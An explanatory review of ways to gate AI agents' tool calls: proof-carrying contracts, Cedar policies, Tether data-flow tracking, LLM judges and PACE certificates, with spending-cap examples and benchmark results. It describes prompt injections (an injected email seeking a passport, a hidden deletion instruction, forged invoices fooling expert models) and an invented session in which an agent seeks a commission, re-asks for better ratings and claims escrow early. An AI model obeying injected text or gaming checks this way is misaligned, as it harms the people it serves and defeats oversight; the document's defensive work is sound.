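In words, take any compliant state that fits what the agent can see. The model must list at least one state that the call may reach from there, and every state it lists must comply with the contract. (The full definition considers only states in which the contract is running.)

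Some of the state may be hidden from the agent, so it has to consider every state that fits its view. Suppose Dana lets the agent see the total only rounded up to the next 100 EUR. If the agent sees 1,300 EUR, the true total could be any amount above 1,200 EUR and up to 1,300 EUR. The agent can still prove that a 600 EUR payment is safe, because even a total of 1,300 EUR leaves room for it. But it can't prove that a 700 EUR payment is safe, even if the true total is 1,210 EUR and the payment would bring it only to 1,930 EUR. If the view hid the total completely, the agent couldn't prove that any payment was safe, because the budget might already be used up.

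The agent can assume that the current state complies. It doesn't have to show that earlier payments stayed within the cap, because the gate already required a proof for each one.

Every real call leads to some state, so if the model lists no reachable states for a call, it doesn't cover that call. Requiring at least one listed state makes the obligation false in such cases. Suppose the tool's developers modelled only payments in euros, so that D lists no states for a payment in dollars. Then "every state it lists complies" is true of a payment of 50,000 USD, because there are no listed states that could break the rule. Without the requirement, the agent could prove the obligation in one line, and the bank would send the money.

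The requirement does not guarantee that the call will finish. Even if a payment hangs forever, the model has to list the states it passes through.

For a given model and view, the obligation is also no stricter than necessary. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if a rule uses the same information and allows only safe calls, then the obligation is true for every call the rule allows.

### Paying 600 EUR and paying 690 EUR

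Here is the proof for the payment of 600 EUR to Aurora:

1. The view shows a total of 1,300 EUR, so c = 1,300.
2. The model lists c′ = 1,300, the state before the tool writes its ledger entry. It therefore lists at least one state.
3. The only other state it lists is c′ = 1,300 + 600 + 20 = 1,920.
4. Both 1,300 and 1,920 are at most 2,000, so every listed state complies.

For 690 EUR, which would fit if there were no fee, the model lists 1,300 and 2,010. Because 2,010 exceeds 2,000, the obligation is false and no proof of it exists.

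An obligation can be false even if the payment would have stayed within the cap. The bank might have charged a fee of only 5 EUR, for a total of 1,995 EUR. The gate refuses because the model allows a fee of 20 EUR, and the agent can't rule that out. If the bank offered binding quotes and the model included them, the agent could get a quote of 5 EUR and then prove that paying 690 EUR is safe.

The ledger is also cautious because, in the version that Ciliberto and colleagues work through, nobody may remove or reduce an entry. If the bank charges 605 EUR for Aurora's payment, the ledger still counts 620 EUR, and the agent can never spend the other 15 EUR. Entries are permanent because charges can arrive late. If the ledger recorded a payment only when its receipt arrived, the agent could issue several payments that each seemed to fit under the cap but together exceeded it. Permanent entries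 also protect Dana after the contract ends, since they already cover any charge that has yet to arrive.

### The gate's loop

Ciliberto and colleagues call their gate the Airlock. Once a contract has started, the gate repeats these steps:

1. It reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. It looks for a request from the agent, without waiting for one. A request names the tool and its input, the number of the view that the agent relied on, and an allowance n, and it includes a proof.
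3. It works out the obligation from the contract and that view, and starts checking the proof in the background.
4. If the checker has accepted the proof and the allowance hasn't run out, the gate runs the call once and waits for the tool to return.
5. If the contract is still running, the gate performs a "control step" and goes back to the beginning.

If the checker rejects the proof, nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message. It can then repair the proof or try a different action.

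The control step handles changes in the world that happen while the agent is thinking. Only the gate can run this step, which waits, takes corrective action or ends the contract, depending on the state.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 EUR, the bill so far is 900 EUR, the jobs cost 60 EUR per hour, and shutting them down can take half an hour. If the only rule were that the bill must not exceed 1,000 EUR, the agent could wait until the bill reached that amount and then go over budget during the shutdown. The constraint therefore requires the bill plus the cost of a shutdown to stay within the budget.

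If each waiting period lasts an hour, the control step can safely wait once, since the bill plus an hour and a half of charges comes to 990 EUR. After that hour, the bill may be 960 EUR. If the control step waited again, the bill could reach 1,050 EUR by the end of a shutdown, so it stops the jobs instead, and the bill ends at 990 EUR at most. The agent can't spend the 30 EUR reserved for the shutdown, because a call to start more jobs must preserve the same constraint.

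The gate doesn't run control steps while a tool is running, so the proof for a call has to cover everything that could happen before the tool returns. As with Agenra, a slow tool also delays every other call.

### Proofs that remain valid for a while

The agent's view of the state may be out of date by the time it finds a proof. To account for this, the agent proves that the call is safe in the state it saw and in every state reachable from there within the allowance of n control steps. The gate can then run the call at any point in that window.

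This is easy for Dana's ledger because only the payment tool adds entries. The total stays at 1,300 EUR however many control steps go by, so the proof for Aurora works for any n.

Now suppose the same budget also pays for a metered data service, which can add up to 10 EUR during each control step and another 10 EUR while a payment is in progress. The control step can switch the service off at no cost if the total gets close to the cap. After seven control steps, the total could reach 1,300 + 70 + 620 + 10 = 2,000 EUR, which is just within the cap. After eight, it could reach 2,010 EUR, so the agent can prove the obligation for n = 7 but not for n = 8. A larger allowance gives the agent more time to find a proof, but it also makes the statement the agent has to prove stronger.

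The allowance is measured in control steps, not seconds, and covers only those steps. If another of the agent's calls has run since the view was taken, the gate rejects the request. This stops two simultaneous payments of 600 EUR from both going through. Once the gate has run one, the other needs a new proof based on a total of 1,920 EUR, and no such proof exists.

### Payment on proof of the goal

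A contract can include a goal as well as limits, because whoever hires an agent wants the job done and the agent's owner wants to be paid for it. The gate can hold the payment in escrow until the agent proves that the goal has been reached.

The escrow payout relies on the requirement that a tool's model list at least one reachable state. The designers remove from the payout tool's model every case in which the goal doesn't hold at the start. The model then lists no reachable states for those cases, so the obligation is false. The agent can therefore collect the money only by proving that the goal holds in every state that fits the view, and throughout the allowed delay.

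For example, in the family trip where an injected email asked for the passport, a travel agency's agent has to obtain a visa and book three nights within the 2,000 EUR cap, at hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The gate holds a separate 300 EUR in escrow for the agency. Once the agent proves that all three nights have confirmed bookings and the visa has been granted, the gate pays the agency without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the gate refunds the family.

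This stops the family from withholding payment for finished work and the agency from collecting early. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach the goal, or that the bank will complete the transfer once the gate has sent the order.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agent keeps trying to cheat or gets misled. It is an invented session with simplified proofs, but it shows how the rules work together:

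- The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies, and the gate refuses.
- The agent asks for a rating and gets 5. It asks again, hoping for a better one, and gets the same 5. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for 900 EUR.
- The agent obeys the injected email and tries to send the passport to an address other than the consulate's, and the gate refuses.
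- The agent asks for its 300 EUR while the visa is still pending. The gate refuses again. After the consulate grants the visa, the same request succeeds.

The gate refuses each time only because the agent has no valid proof. It doesn't need to detect the commission.

### Asking an expert

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the rating comes from what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. An expert can be a language model with a fixed prompt, an image model or a human reviewer. The parties choose the expert when they sign the contract, and agree to treat its recorded answer as true under that contract. The gate stores each answer, so an agent that submits the same hotel and evidence again gets the same rating.

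Dana's company could have an expert judge whether an invoice matches the goods that arrived. A payment would then need the expert's recorded "yes", and the proof would refer to that record.

Untrusted text can mislead an expert that reads it. A hotel could write its description to get a higher score from the rating model, and a forged invoice could contain instructions for the model that checks invoices. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the expert approved. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on hostile examples, fixing which evidence they receive and limiting repeated attempts. These measures should make attacks less likely, but a hard limit on spending still seems wise even when an expert approves each payment.

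### The compliance theorem

The central theorem in the paper by Ciliberto and colleagues states that C(s) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It has four assumptions:

1. **Sound checking:** if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
2. **Coverage:** the tool models list every state that the real tools can reach.
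3. **Initialization and control:** the control step starts the contract only in a compliant state, and from any compliant state it passes only through compliant states.
4. **Execution integrity:** the gate follows its loop exactly. In particular, it runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each one, and runs the same call that the proof was about.

The proof is by induction on the operations the gate performs. The contract starts in a compliant state because of the assumption about control. Now suppose some operation starts in a compliant state.

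If the operation is a control step, the same assumption ensures that every state in its model complies. Coverage guarantees that the real step reaches only those states, so the contract remains compliant throughout.

If the operation is a tool call, the checker has accepted a proof of its obligation, so the obligation is true. The obligation applies to every compliant state that fits the view and every state reachable from one in up to n control steps. The gate has confirmed that at most n control steps and no other calls have happened since the view was taken, so the actual starting state is one of these. Every state that the model lists for the call therefore complies, and by coverage the real call reaches only listed states.

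Either way, the next operation also starts in a compliant state, so the same argument applies to it. If a tool never returns, the contract still complies for as long as the tool runs.

None of these steps depends on the agent's goals, so the theorem applies even to a hijacked agent. But if the agent could bypass the gate, the total could change in ways the models don't include, and coverage would fail.

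The theorem is about the state, which is a set of records. Protecting real money also requires fidelity (the records accurately describe the world) and adequacy (the written limits are enough to secure what Dana wanted).

Ciliberto and colleagues also formalized the framework in Lean 4. Their code contains the definitions, explicit assumptions and checked proofs. The paper doesn't specify which results the formalization covers, so readers have to check the code. Checking the argument in Lean guards against a mistake in the induction, but it can't confirm that the bank never charges more than 20 EUR.

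They report no measurements of how often agents find the proofs they need, how long the search takes, or how many tasks agents complete. They only propose an evaluation, which would measure proof-search time, the number of requests that expire before approval, and the total cost compared with other safeguards. It would also report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals.

### Action certificates

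*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes and tests a simpler kind of certificate for tool calls. The certificate is based on Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about programs through conditions that hold before and after each step.

A developer writes a machine-checkable precondition and postcondition for every action. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks the precondition, runs the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. Certificates for successive actions form a chain, in which each action must start in the state where the previous one ended. In an invented medical example, an order for a standard dose of a blood thinner requires a kidney-function score of at least 25. The patient's score is 22, so the gate blocks the order.

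The agent doesn't have to find a proof, because the gate can evaluate the conditions itself. But the gate can check the postcondition only after the action has happened. Suppose Dana's company required only that the supplier be on the approved list as a precondition, and used "total commitments are at most 2,000 EUR" as the postcondition. The gate would let the 690 EUR payment through. If the bank charged the full fee, the total would be 2,010 EUR, and the postcondition check would fail only after the money had gone.

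To stop the payment in advance, the developer would have to include the fee in the precondition, requiring the current total plus the amount plus 20 EUR to be at most 2,000 EUR. That is easy for one cap and one fee, but with many tools and limits, somebody has to work out the right precondition for each action. Nothing in the certificate shows that the precondition is strong enough to guarantee the postcondition. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the gate uses the cap and the tool model to derive what the agent must prove.

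Koomullil tested the certificates on an agent that used GPT-5 to manage files in a sandbox. Koomullil planned to attack the agent with prompt injections, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the sessions to test the gate independently of the agent's behaviour.

| Gate | Unsafe actions blocked | Permitted destructive actions blocked |
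|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Preconditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The Lean gate's result was well short of Koomullil's 95% target, mostly because of how the test counted unsafe actions. One attack made six deletions in a row under a rule that allowed five. The gate permitted five and blocked the sixth, as the rule required, but the test counted the five as failures. The remaining failure was a real gap, because the developer's rule for moving files didn't check how recently someone had changed them. Of the 13 actions that a rule was meant to stop, the gate blocked 12.

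These are small numbers from five tasks, so they don't establish how the gate would perform elsewhere. No action that violated a written rule got through. One dangerous action did get through because no rule covered it, so the difficulty in these tasks was writing a complete set of rules.

Koomullil also points out that the Lean proofs behind these certificates use no axioms, not even Lean's standard ones. This rules out hidden mathematical assumptions, but a condition could still be badly chosen. Rechecking a certificate usually takes less than a tenth of a second. These results don't answer the question that Ciliberto and colleagues leave open, because an agent in Koomullil's system never has to search for a proof.

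### When the agent finds no proof in time

The most serious practical objection to Proof-Carrying Contracts is that they can block safe calls. The logic is so expressive that no algorithm can decide every obligation, and even when a proof exists, the agent may not find it before the allowance runs out. The gate then refuses the call. This protects Dana's cap, but Aurora, the supplier, doesn't get paid and may stop delivering.

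Ciliberto and colleagues accept that agents' ability to do their work depends on finding proofs. Their main answer is to do most of the reasoning in advance and reuse it. They propose "capability modules", each of which packages the tools for one service with models of those tools and some proven facts about them.

A payment module might include a lemma (a proven statement that later proofs can use) stating that a payment raises the total by at most its amount plus 20 EUR. The agent then doesn't have to reason about ledger entries and bank instructions each time. For Aurora, it only needs to show that 1,300 + 620 is at most 2,000, which Lean's existing automation can do. Another company with a different budget could use the same lemma. For harder cases, the agent can hand the search for a proof to a separate prover.

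Modules can also be combined. A travel contract could join a payment module to a booking module and keep the proofs that came with each, provided that each module allows for any interference from the other service. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module must describe what can happen to the account when the agent isn't making a payment. If the contract adds a rule that links the two services, such as one requiring a register to match each booking to its payment, somebody has to prove that the existing tools keep that register accurate.

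This answer seems convincing for spending limits, because the proof obligations are short sums. It is weaker for contracts with many interacting clauses or much hidden information, where each new situation may need an argument that no module contains. It also works only if someone has already built and proved the modules. A bank might do this for its payment service because thousands of customers would use it, but a company with an unusual internal tool would have to build and prove its own modules.

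Better provers and lemmas also can't help when the obligation is false, as it is for the payment of 690 EUR. An agent that keeps failing to prove an obligation should try to disprove it before searching further for a proof. Here a single counterexample, a fee of 20 EUR, would be enough to disprove it and would show Dana why the payment didn't go through.

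## When the gate can decide for itself

The gate could have refused the 690 EUR payment without requiring a proof. It had the total so far, the amount and the largest possible fee, and only needed to add them. If a gate can do this for every call, there seems to be little reason to make agents supply proofs.

The argument against per-call proofs has four steps:

1. An algorithm can decide most of the policies that companies deploy. It always finishes, and it always gives the right answer.
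2. A policy engine can run this algorithm fast enough to check every tool call.
3. Developers can verify the engine once, so that trusting its answers is about as safe as trusting a proof checker.
4. A proof from the agent therefore adds no assurance. It does add work and a new way to fail, because the agent may not find a proof even when the call is safe.

The first step is the hardest to assess because companies rarely publish their policies. The rules in vendors' examples are mostly comparisons and list lookups, such as allowing refunds below 500 USD. But they may be this simple partly because a company can't deploy a rule that its engine can't decide. The evidence for the second and third steps is better, and much of it comes from a language called Cedar.

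### How Cedar decides

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Dana's company could write two rules in it:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"dana-agent", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource in SupplierList::"approved" &&
       context.committed + context.amount + 20 <= 2000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.suspended };
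```

The engine allows a request only if it satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rule. A payment of 600 EUR to Aurora brings the sum to 1,920, which satisfies the permit rule, so the payment goes through if Aurora isn't suspended. A payment of 690 EUR brings the sum to 2,010, which satisfies no permit rule, so the engine denies the request.

Cedar has no loops, so evaluating a rule always finishes, but it can end in an error. For example, the forbid rule produces an error if Aurora's record has no `suspended` field. The engine ignores rules that produce errors, so it would allow the payment. Cedar's validator compares the rules with a description of the data they will receive. It catches such mistakes in advance, provided that the data fits the description.

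To check the engine, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues wrote a short model of it in Lean and proved seven properties (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024), including that a satisfied forbid rule always blocks the request, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever.

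In production, though, AWS runs a separate engine written in Rust instead of the Lean model, because code generated from Lean would be hard to debug and maintain. The developers generate millions of random policies and requests and check that both versions give the same answers. This and related tests found another 21 bugs but missed others, including one in the Rust version of the `in` operator, which the rule above uses to check whether Aurora is on the approved list.

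The third step of the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, because the proofs cover the model, and only tests check whether the engine that makes the decisions matches it. But Cai and colleagues found that proof checkers have bugs too.

The second step is much safer. In the random tests, the Rust engine took a median of 10 microseconds to make a decision. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that decisions in real applications typically take less than a millisecond. An agent is unlikely to find and submit a proof that quickly.

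### Cedar applied to tool calls

AWS sells a service that applies Cedar to agents. It became generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer attaches its rules to a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every call that the rules don't permit. It also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block. Like any gate, it can't check calls that bypass it.

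In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity. The gate can therefore check that the quantity is at least 50, but not that it matches the order. If the discount tool doesn't look up the order itself, the model could write 50 for an order of 10.

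Dana's cap raises a similar problem. A rule in this service can refer to the call's arguments, the login token and the clock. None of these is a good source for the 1,300 EUR already committed. The model writes the arguments, and the token's contents go out of date with the next payment. Standard Cedar also stores no record of earlier calls, so it gives the same answer to identical requests and can't distinguish the twenty-fifth order of 2,000 USD in a week from the twenty-sixth.

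In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that lets rules refer to earlier calls. AgentCore supports it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a rule can test whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or keep a running total. For example, a rule might allow a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour.

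These rules are easy to get wrong because a single word can change the result. Suppose an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 USD at once, under a cap of 5,000 USD. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requested transfers, it refuses the third.

Rules about history can also slow decisions as the log grows, and they depend on a log with reliable timestamps. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar policies don't work on these rules. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of one session, so Dana's company would still need a shared record to enforce the cap.

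### Tracking where data has gone

A payment call states who gets paid and how much, but a shell command may not reveal what it will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built an engine for agents that run such commands. In their main example, an agent does three things:

1. It uploads `report.txt` to an outside website.
2. It copies a sensitive inventory of the company's servers into `report.txt`.
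3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The first and third commands are identical, but only the first should run.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

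The engine's memory is a state ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is a label for the most sensitive thing the agent has read, P is the agent's privilege level, and σ gives the label of each file or other resource. In the example, labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and ⊔ picks the higher of two labels. (A second set of labels records whether data is trusted.) The main rules for updating the state are:

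| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Agent reads file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| Agent writes to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| Agent copies file r to file d | σ(d) becomes σ(r), or the label of d's folder if that is higher |

The copy in step 2 changes the label of `report.txt` from Public to Sensitive, so a rule that allows only Public files to be uploaded blocks step 3. Passing the inventory through several temporary files wouldn't get around the rule, because each copy keeps the Sensitive label.

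Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the engine in Lean, similar to Cedar's. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, and a refused action leaves the state unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, including that Secret data never leaves the local machines and that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't raise its own privileges. These guarantees hold for any starting state and any sequence of allowed actions, however long.

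This is the strongest support for the third step of the argument. The proofs work by induction, as in the compliance theorem for Proof-Carrying Contracts, where each step of the induction relied on a new proof from the agent. Here the rules guarantee that every action they allow is safe, so the agent doesn't need to supply any proofs.

The team, most of whom work at Google, tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared it with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command.

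| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, so it excludes runs that used databases or background processes. Tether can block these, but it can't yet follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by repeatedly testing it on runs from the same benchmarks, so the policy might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. By their count, 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content. An agent might put malicious code in a file that it has permission to edit, and no rule about data flows would catch that.

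The theorems also assume that system calls are translated correctly into actions. When the team had an AI agent attack an early version, the agent succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether didn't handle hard links, which give one file several names. By the third version, the attacks no longer succeeded.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies a similar approach to ordinary tool calls. Its rules can refer to earlier events, and a Lean proof shows that its decisions always match a separate definition of what the rules mean. On τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. After refusing a call, the system can compute a corrected one and prove that the policy allows it. The gate's own software produces this proof, so the agent doesn't have to.

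### Letting a language model decide

Google Cloud's semantic governance policies, in preview since November 2026, let companies write rules in plain English instead of a formal policy language. A language model evaluates each proposed call using the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools and the rules. By default, a call must both follow the rules and match what the user asked for.

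*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. One of the planning documents the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

A judge can therefore consider what Dana meant, which Cedar can't. Dana's company could write "pay only for goods that Dana ordered", and the judge might notice that the conversation never mentions the goods on a forged invoice. But the judge is a language model reading a conversation that may contain the attacker's text. Google warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary", and recommends trying the policies in a test mode first and using them alongside other controls. The service also doesn't check responses that the model streams piece by piece.

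A judge seems a poor choice for rules that an engine can decide. One of Google's examples blocks automatic refunds above 75 USD, which Cedar could enforce with a single comparison and the same result every time. Tether's tests also support this, although they involved Anthropic's judge and not Google's. Even when given the exact policy, Auto Mode missed 37 of the 344 attacks, partly because it inconsistently allowed requests to sites that weren't on the approved list.

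### Why checking a tool in advance may not be enough

A company could avoid both proofs and engines by reviewing each tool before installing it and then letting its calls run unchecked. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unsafe under certain conditions.

The paper's example is an email skill, a package of code and written instructions that an agent can load. The code always sends whatever text the model gives it, and the instructions tell the model what to write. One version of the instructions tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while a malicious version tells it to copy in a password from the conversation. Both versions of the skill have the same code, so a reviewer who examines only the code has to judge them alike, even with a formal proof.

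To state the theorem, Li and colleagues define when a gate is sound. A sound gate stops checking a tool's output only if that output doesn't reveal secrets. More exactly, if someone changes a secret and nothing else, the probabilities of the possible outputs may change by at most a small amount δ. This has to hold in every situation an attacker could create. The theorem has two main conditions:

- **C1:** the review gives the same judgement to a safe version of the tool and to one that leaks.
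- **C2:** the attacker can create a situation in which the second version does leak.

If both hold, a sound gate that relies on the review must keep checking both versions, because they get the same judgement and the gate therefore treats them the same way. If it stopped checking the safe version, it would also stop checking the leaking one, which would reveal the secret in the situation described in C2.

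Most of the effort goes into showing that C1 holds. If the template were in the code, a reviewer could tell the versions apart, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer engines over proofs from agents. A proof about a particular call arrives just before the call runs, when the gate can see the actual text of the email.

### Certificates that hold the inputs to a decision

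Li and colleagues also built PACE, a system that decides each call at that moment. It combines an engine with certificates that someone else can check.

PACE first checks whether untrusted text or protected data could have influenced the call. It keeps a graph of how information has moved between documents, tools and arguments. If a path leads from such a source to an unsafe action, PACE looks for a set of links to cut, which often means blocking the call. It also checks that the user's request authorizes the call's effects, using nine conditions on matters such as budgets and expiry.

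The certificates record what went into these decisions, including the version of the rules, the sources and the proposed cut. A verifier rebuilds the graph from the log and confirms that no path remains after the cut. It doesn't have to find a cut itself or confirm that PACE chose the minimum cut. It verifies the user's authority by repeating the nine checks. The certificate therefore works much like a proof, although it contains no derivation in a formal logic. But if the log omits a flow of information, PACE and the verifier will both miss it.

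Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. Compared with other defences across 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse in three. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most successful type of attack worked 99.84% of the time without a defence and 5.09% with PACE. Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by at most three percentage points. An attacker that adapted to the defence reached 21 of 30 targets without PACE and none with it.

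However, the full guarantee doesn't cover the version that was tested. In the guaranteed version, a call can run only if the cut stays in place. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's request authorizes it. It can also repair a call and run the repaired call without checking it again.

These exceptions greatly affect how much work agents can complete. In the AgentDyn benchmark, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. On a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks, agents completed 66.7% with no defence, none with the path check alone and 33.3% with the full tested version. The guaranteed version might therefore block much more legitimate work, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

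### Would replaying the decision do as well?

An engine like Cedar always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so anyone who has the policy and the inputs can check a decision by rerunning the engine. If this is as good as checking a proof, the argument against per-call proofs still holds. A proof might do better in four situations.

In the first case, the evidence is scattered among organizations. Suppose a payment to Aurora needs credentials from Finance, Purchasing and an outside auditor, each on a different server. The gate may not know where to look, or may not have access. The agent can collect the credentials, as Alice's program did for the course web page. It could then send them without a proof and let an engine work out what they imply, which would take almost no time for the nine-line derivation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from collecting the credentials. A proof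 also helps if the organizations use different policy languages, because the bank's checker can then check Finance's reasoning without running Finance's engine, or if the logic is so expressive that a search might never end.

A proof might also help someone who doesn't trust the engine's operator. If Dana's company tells the bank that its engine returned "allow", the bank has to trust the company. The bank could run Cedar itself in a few microseconds, but it would need every rule that might apply, since leaving out one forbid rule could change the answer. The company may not want to share its rules. A proof could reveal less, because it needs only the premises it uses. This advantage shrinks if the policy contains forbid rules, because the proof must then also show that none of them applies. Neither method shows that commitments are actually 1,300 EUR.

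Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having a third party run the gate. Both sides would first confirm remotely which software the gate is running. This would work equally well for an engine. A language model's verdict is harder to verify, because a second run may give a different answer.

Replaying a decision is harder years later. An auditor who examines the Aurora payment in 2029 needs the rules and data from the day of the payment, and the same version of the engine, because a bug fix in a newer version might change the answer. For rules about history, the auditor also needs the log of earlier calls, which the company may have deleted because it contained sensitive information. A stored proof could still be checked even if the log is gone, provided it relied on a signed statement that commitments were 1,300 EUR. But the company could store that statement with the policy and the request and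 replay the decision from those, much as PACE does. Replay would then work just as well, and the company wouldn't need to collect proofs from its agents.

The case for proofs is strongest when no engine can decide whether an action stays within a limit, because then there is no decision to replay. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that an engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide immediately, whereas a proof checker can enforce any precise condition. They add that whoever writes an engine's rules has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. With a self-driving car, for example, it is easy to define a crash but hard to list every situation in which braking could lead to one.

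This objection has little force for Dana's cap. If c is the current total, which already complies, and a is the amount of the payment, the tool model allows only two results, c and c + a + 20. The agent's obligation is therefore true exactly when

c + a + 20 ≤ 2,000

Someone can prove this equivalence once. After that, an engine that tests the inequality allows exactly the payments that an agent could prove safe, and it never refuses a safe payment because the agent ran out of time.

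Tether is a better example. No algorithm can always work out from system calls which data a program used, so Tether assumes the program used everything it opened. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens secret files, and Tether blocks what the agent does next even if nothing from those files appears in the results. Such cases caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. In principle, an agent could prove that its output doesn't depend on the secret files. Even if agents always managed this, it would prevent false alarms in only about 1% of the harmless runs in these tests. The share could be larger for other work, particularly where agents write programs for others to run.

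These numbers suggest using an engine first and asking the agent for a proof only when the engine can't establish that a call is safe. Cai and colleagues take the same approach with programs in the Linux kernel. For this to work, the company has to state the limit it cares about separately from the engine's rules. Otherwise the only thing left to prove would be that the engine allows the call, which is false when the engine has refused it.

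## Who checks a proof, and what they take on trust

The owner of the computer that runs a gate may have reasons to let a bad payment through or block a good one, whether the gate runs an engine or checks proofs. A proof helps because anyone can recheck it. But every check depends on the checker, the gate around it and the records the proof starts from.

### Five possible verifiers

At least five parties could check the payment to Aurora:

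| Who checks | What they can see | What they could gain by cheating | Whom their verdict convinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's payment server | The call, the account and the real fee | Fees on payments it should refuse | The bank |
| The firm that hosts the agent | Everything the agent reads and does | Pay for unfinished work, or business for its partners | The host |
| A gateway at Dana's company | The company's rules, credentials and ledger | An excuse not to pay for finished work | The company |
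| A third party that both sides accept | Whatever the two sides give it | Favours from one side | Both sides |
| A later auditor | Stored requests, proofs and records | Repeat business from the company | Regulators, courts and shareholders |

The bank can check whether someone entitled to use the account signed the request. It can't check Dana's cap unless it sees every commitment, and the company may have made some through another bank.

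The host sees the most, but clients also have the most reason to doubt it, because it may have interests of its own, like the travel agency with its hotel commission. Running the check still helps the host avoid sending requests that another gate would reject.

The company's gateway is the natural choice to enforce the cap, since the company keeps the ledger and loses money if the cap fails. (An employee who colludes with a supplier could still alter the ledger or replace the checker.) But if the agent belongs to another firm and gets paid on completion, the company could save money by claiming the work isn't finished. A gate run by a third party avoids this conflict of interest. In the design Ciliberto and colleagues propose, both sides can read the gate's log of accepted requests and proofs.

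An auditor can't stop a payment but can recheck its proof years later with a corrected checker. By 2029 researchers will probably have found more bugs in the checkers of 2026, so the auditor might discover that an old proof was accepted only because of a bug. The auditor needs reliable timestamps, because someone could construct a missing proof after the payment.

The gateway, the bank and the auditor can each check the same proof, so none of them has to trust another to confirm that the proof's steps are valid. But all three rely on the ledger's figure of 1,300 EUR, which checking the proof doesn't verify.

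### How small a checker can be

In the original proof-carrying code, the host had to trust both the proof checker and the procedure that turned a program into the statement to be proved. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure was a large program, with 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system. A bug in it could produce an easily proved statement for an unsafe program.

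Foundational proof-carrying code removes that procedure from the trusted base. The host defines, in logic, what each machine instruction does and what counts as safe, and the producer must prove the program safe directly from those definitions. The producer can still use a verification condition as a shortcut, but must first prove that the shortcut is valid.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker built for this approach. Its trusted code is less than 2,700 lines, including the logic and the definition of safety, so one person could read all of it carefully. The producer has more work to do, because its proofs have to start from individual machine instructions.

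For a payment to Aurora, the tool model takes the place of the machine instructions. A smaller checker would not make the tool model's assumption about the bank's maximum fee any safer.

### Axioms and the Lean kernel

Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, whose proof checker is called the kernel. Lean also includes a lot of software that helps people and AI systems find proofs. Errors in that software do no harm as long as the kernel checks the resulting proof.

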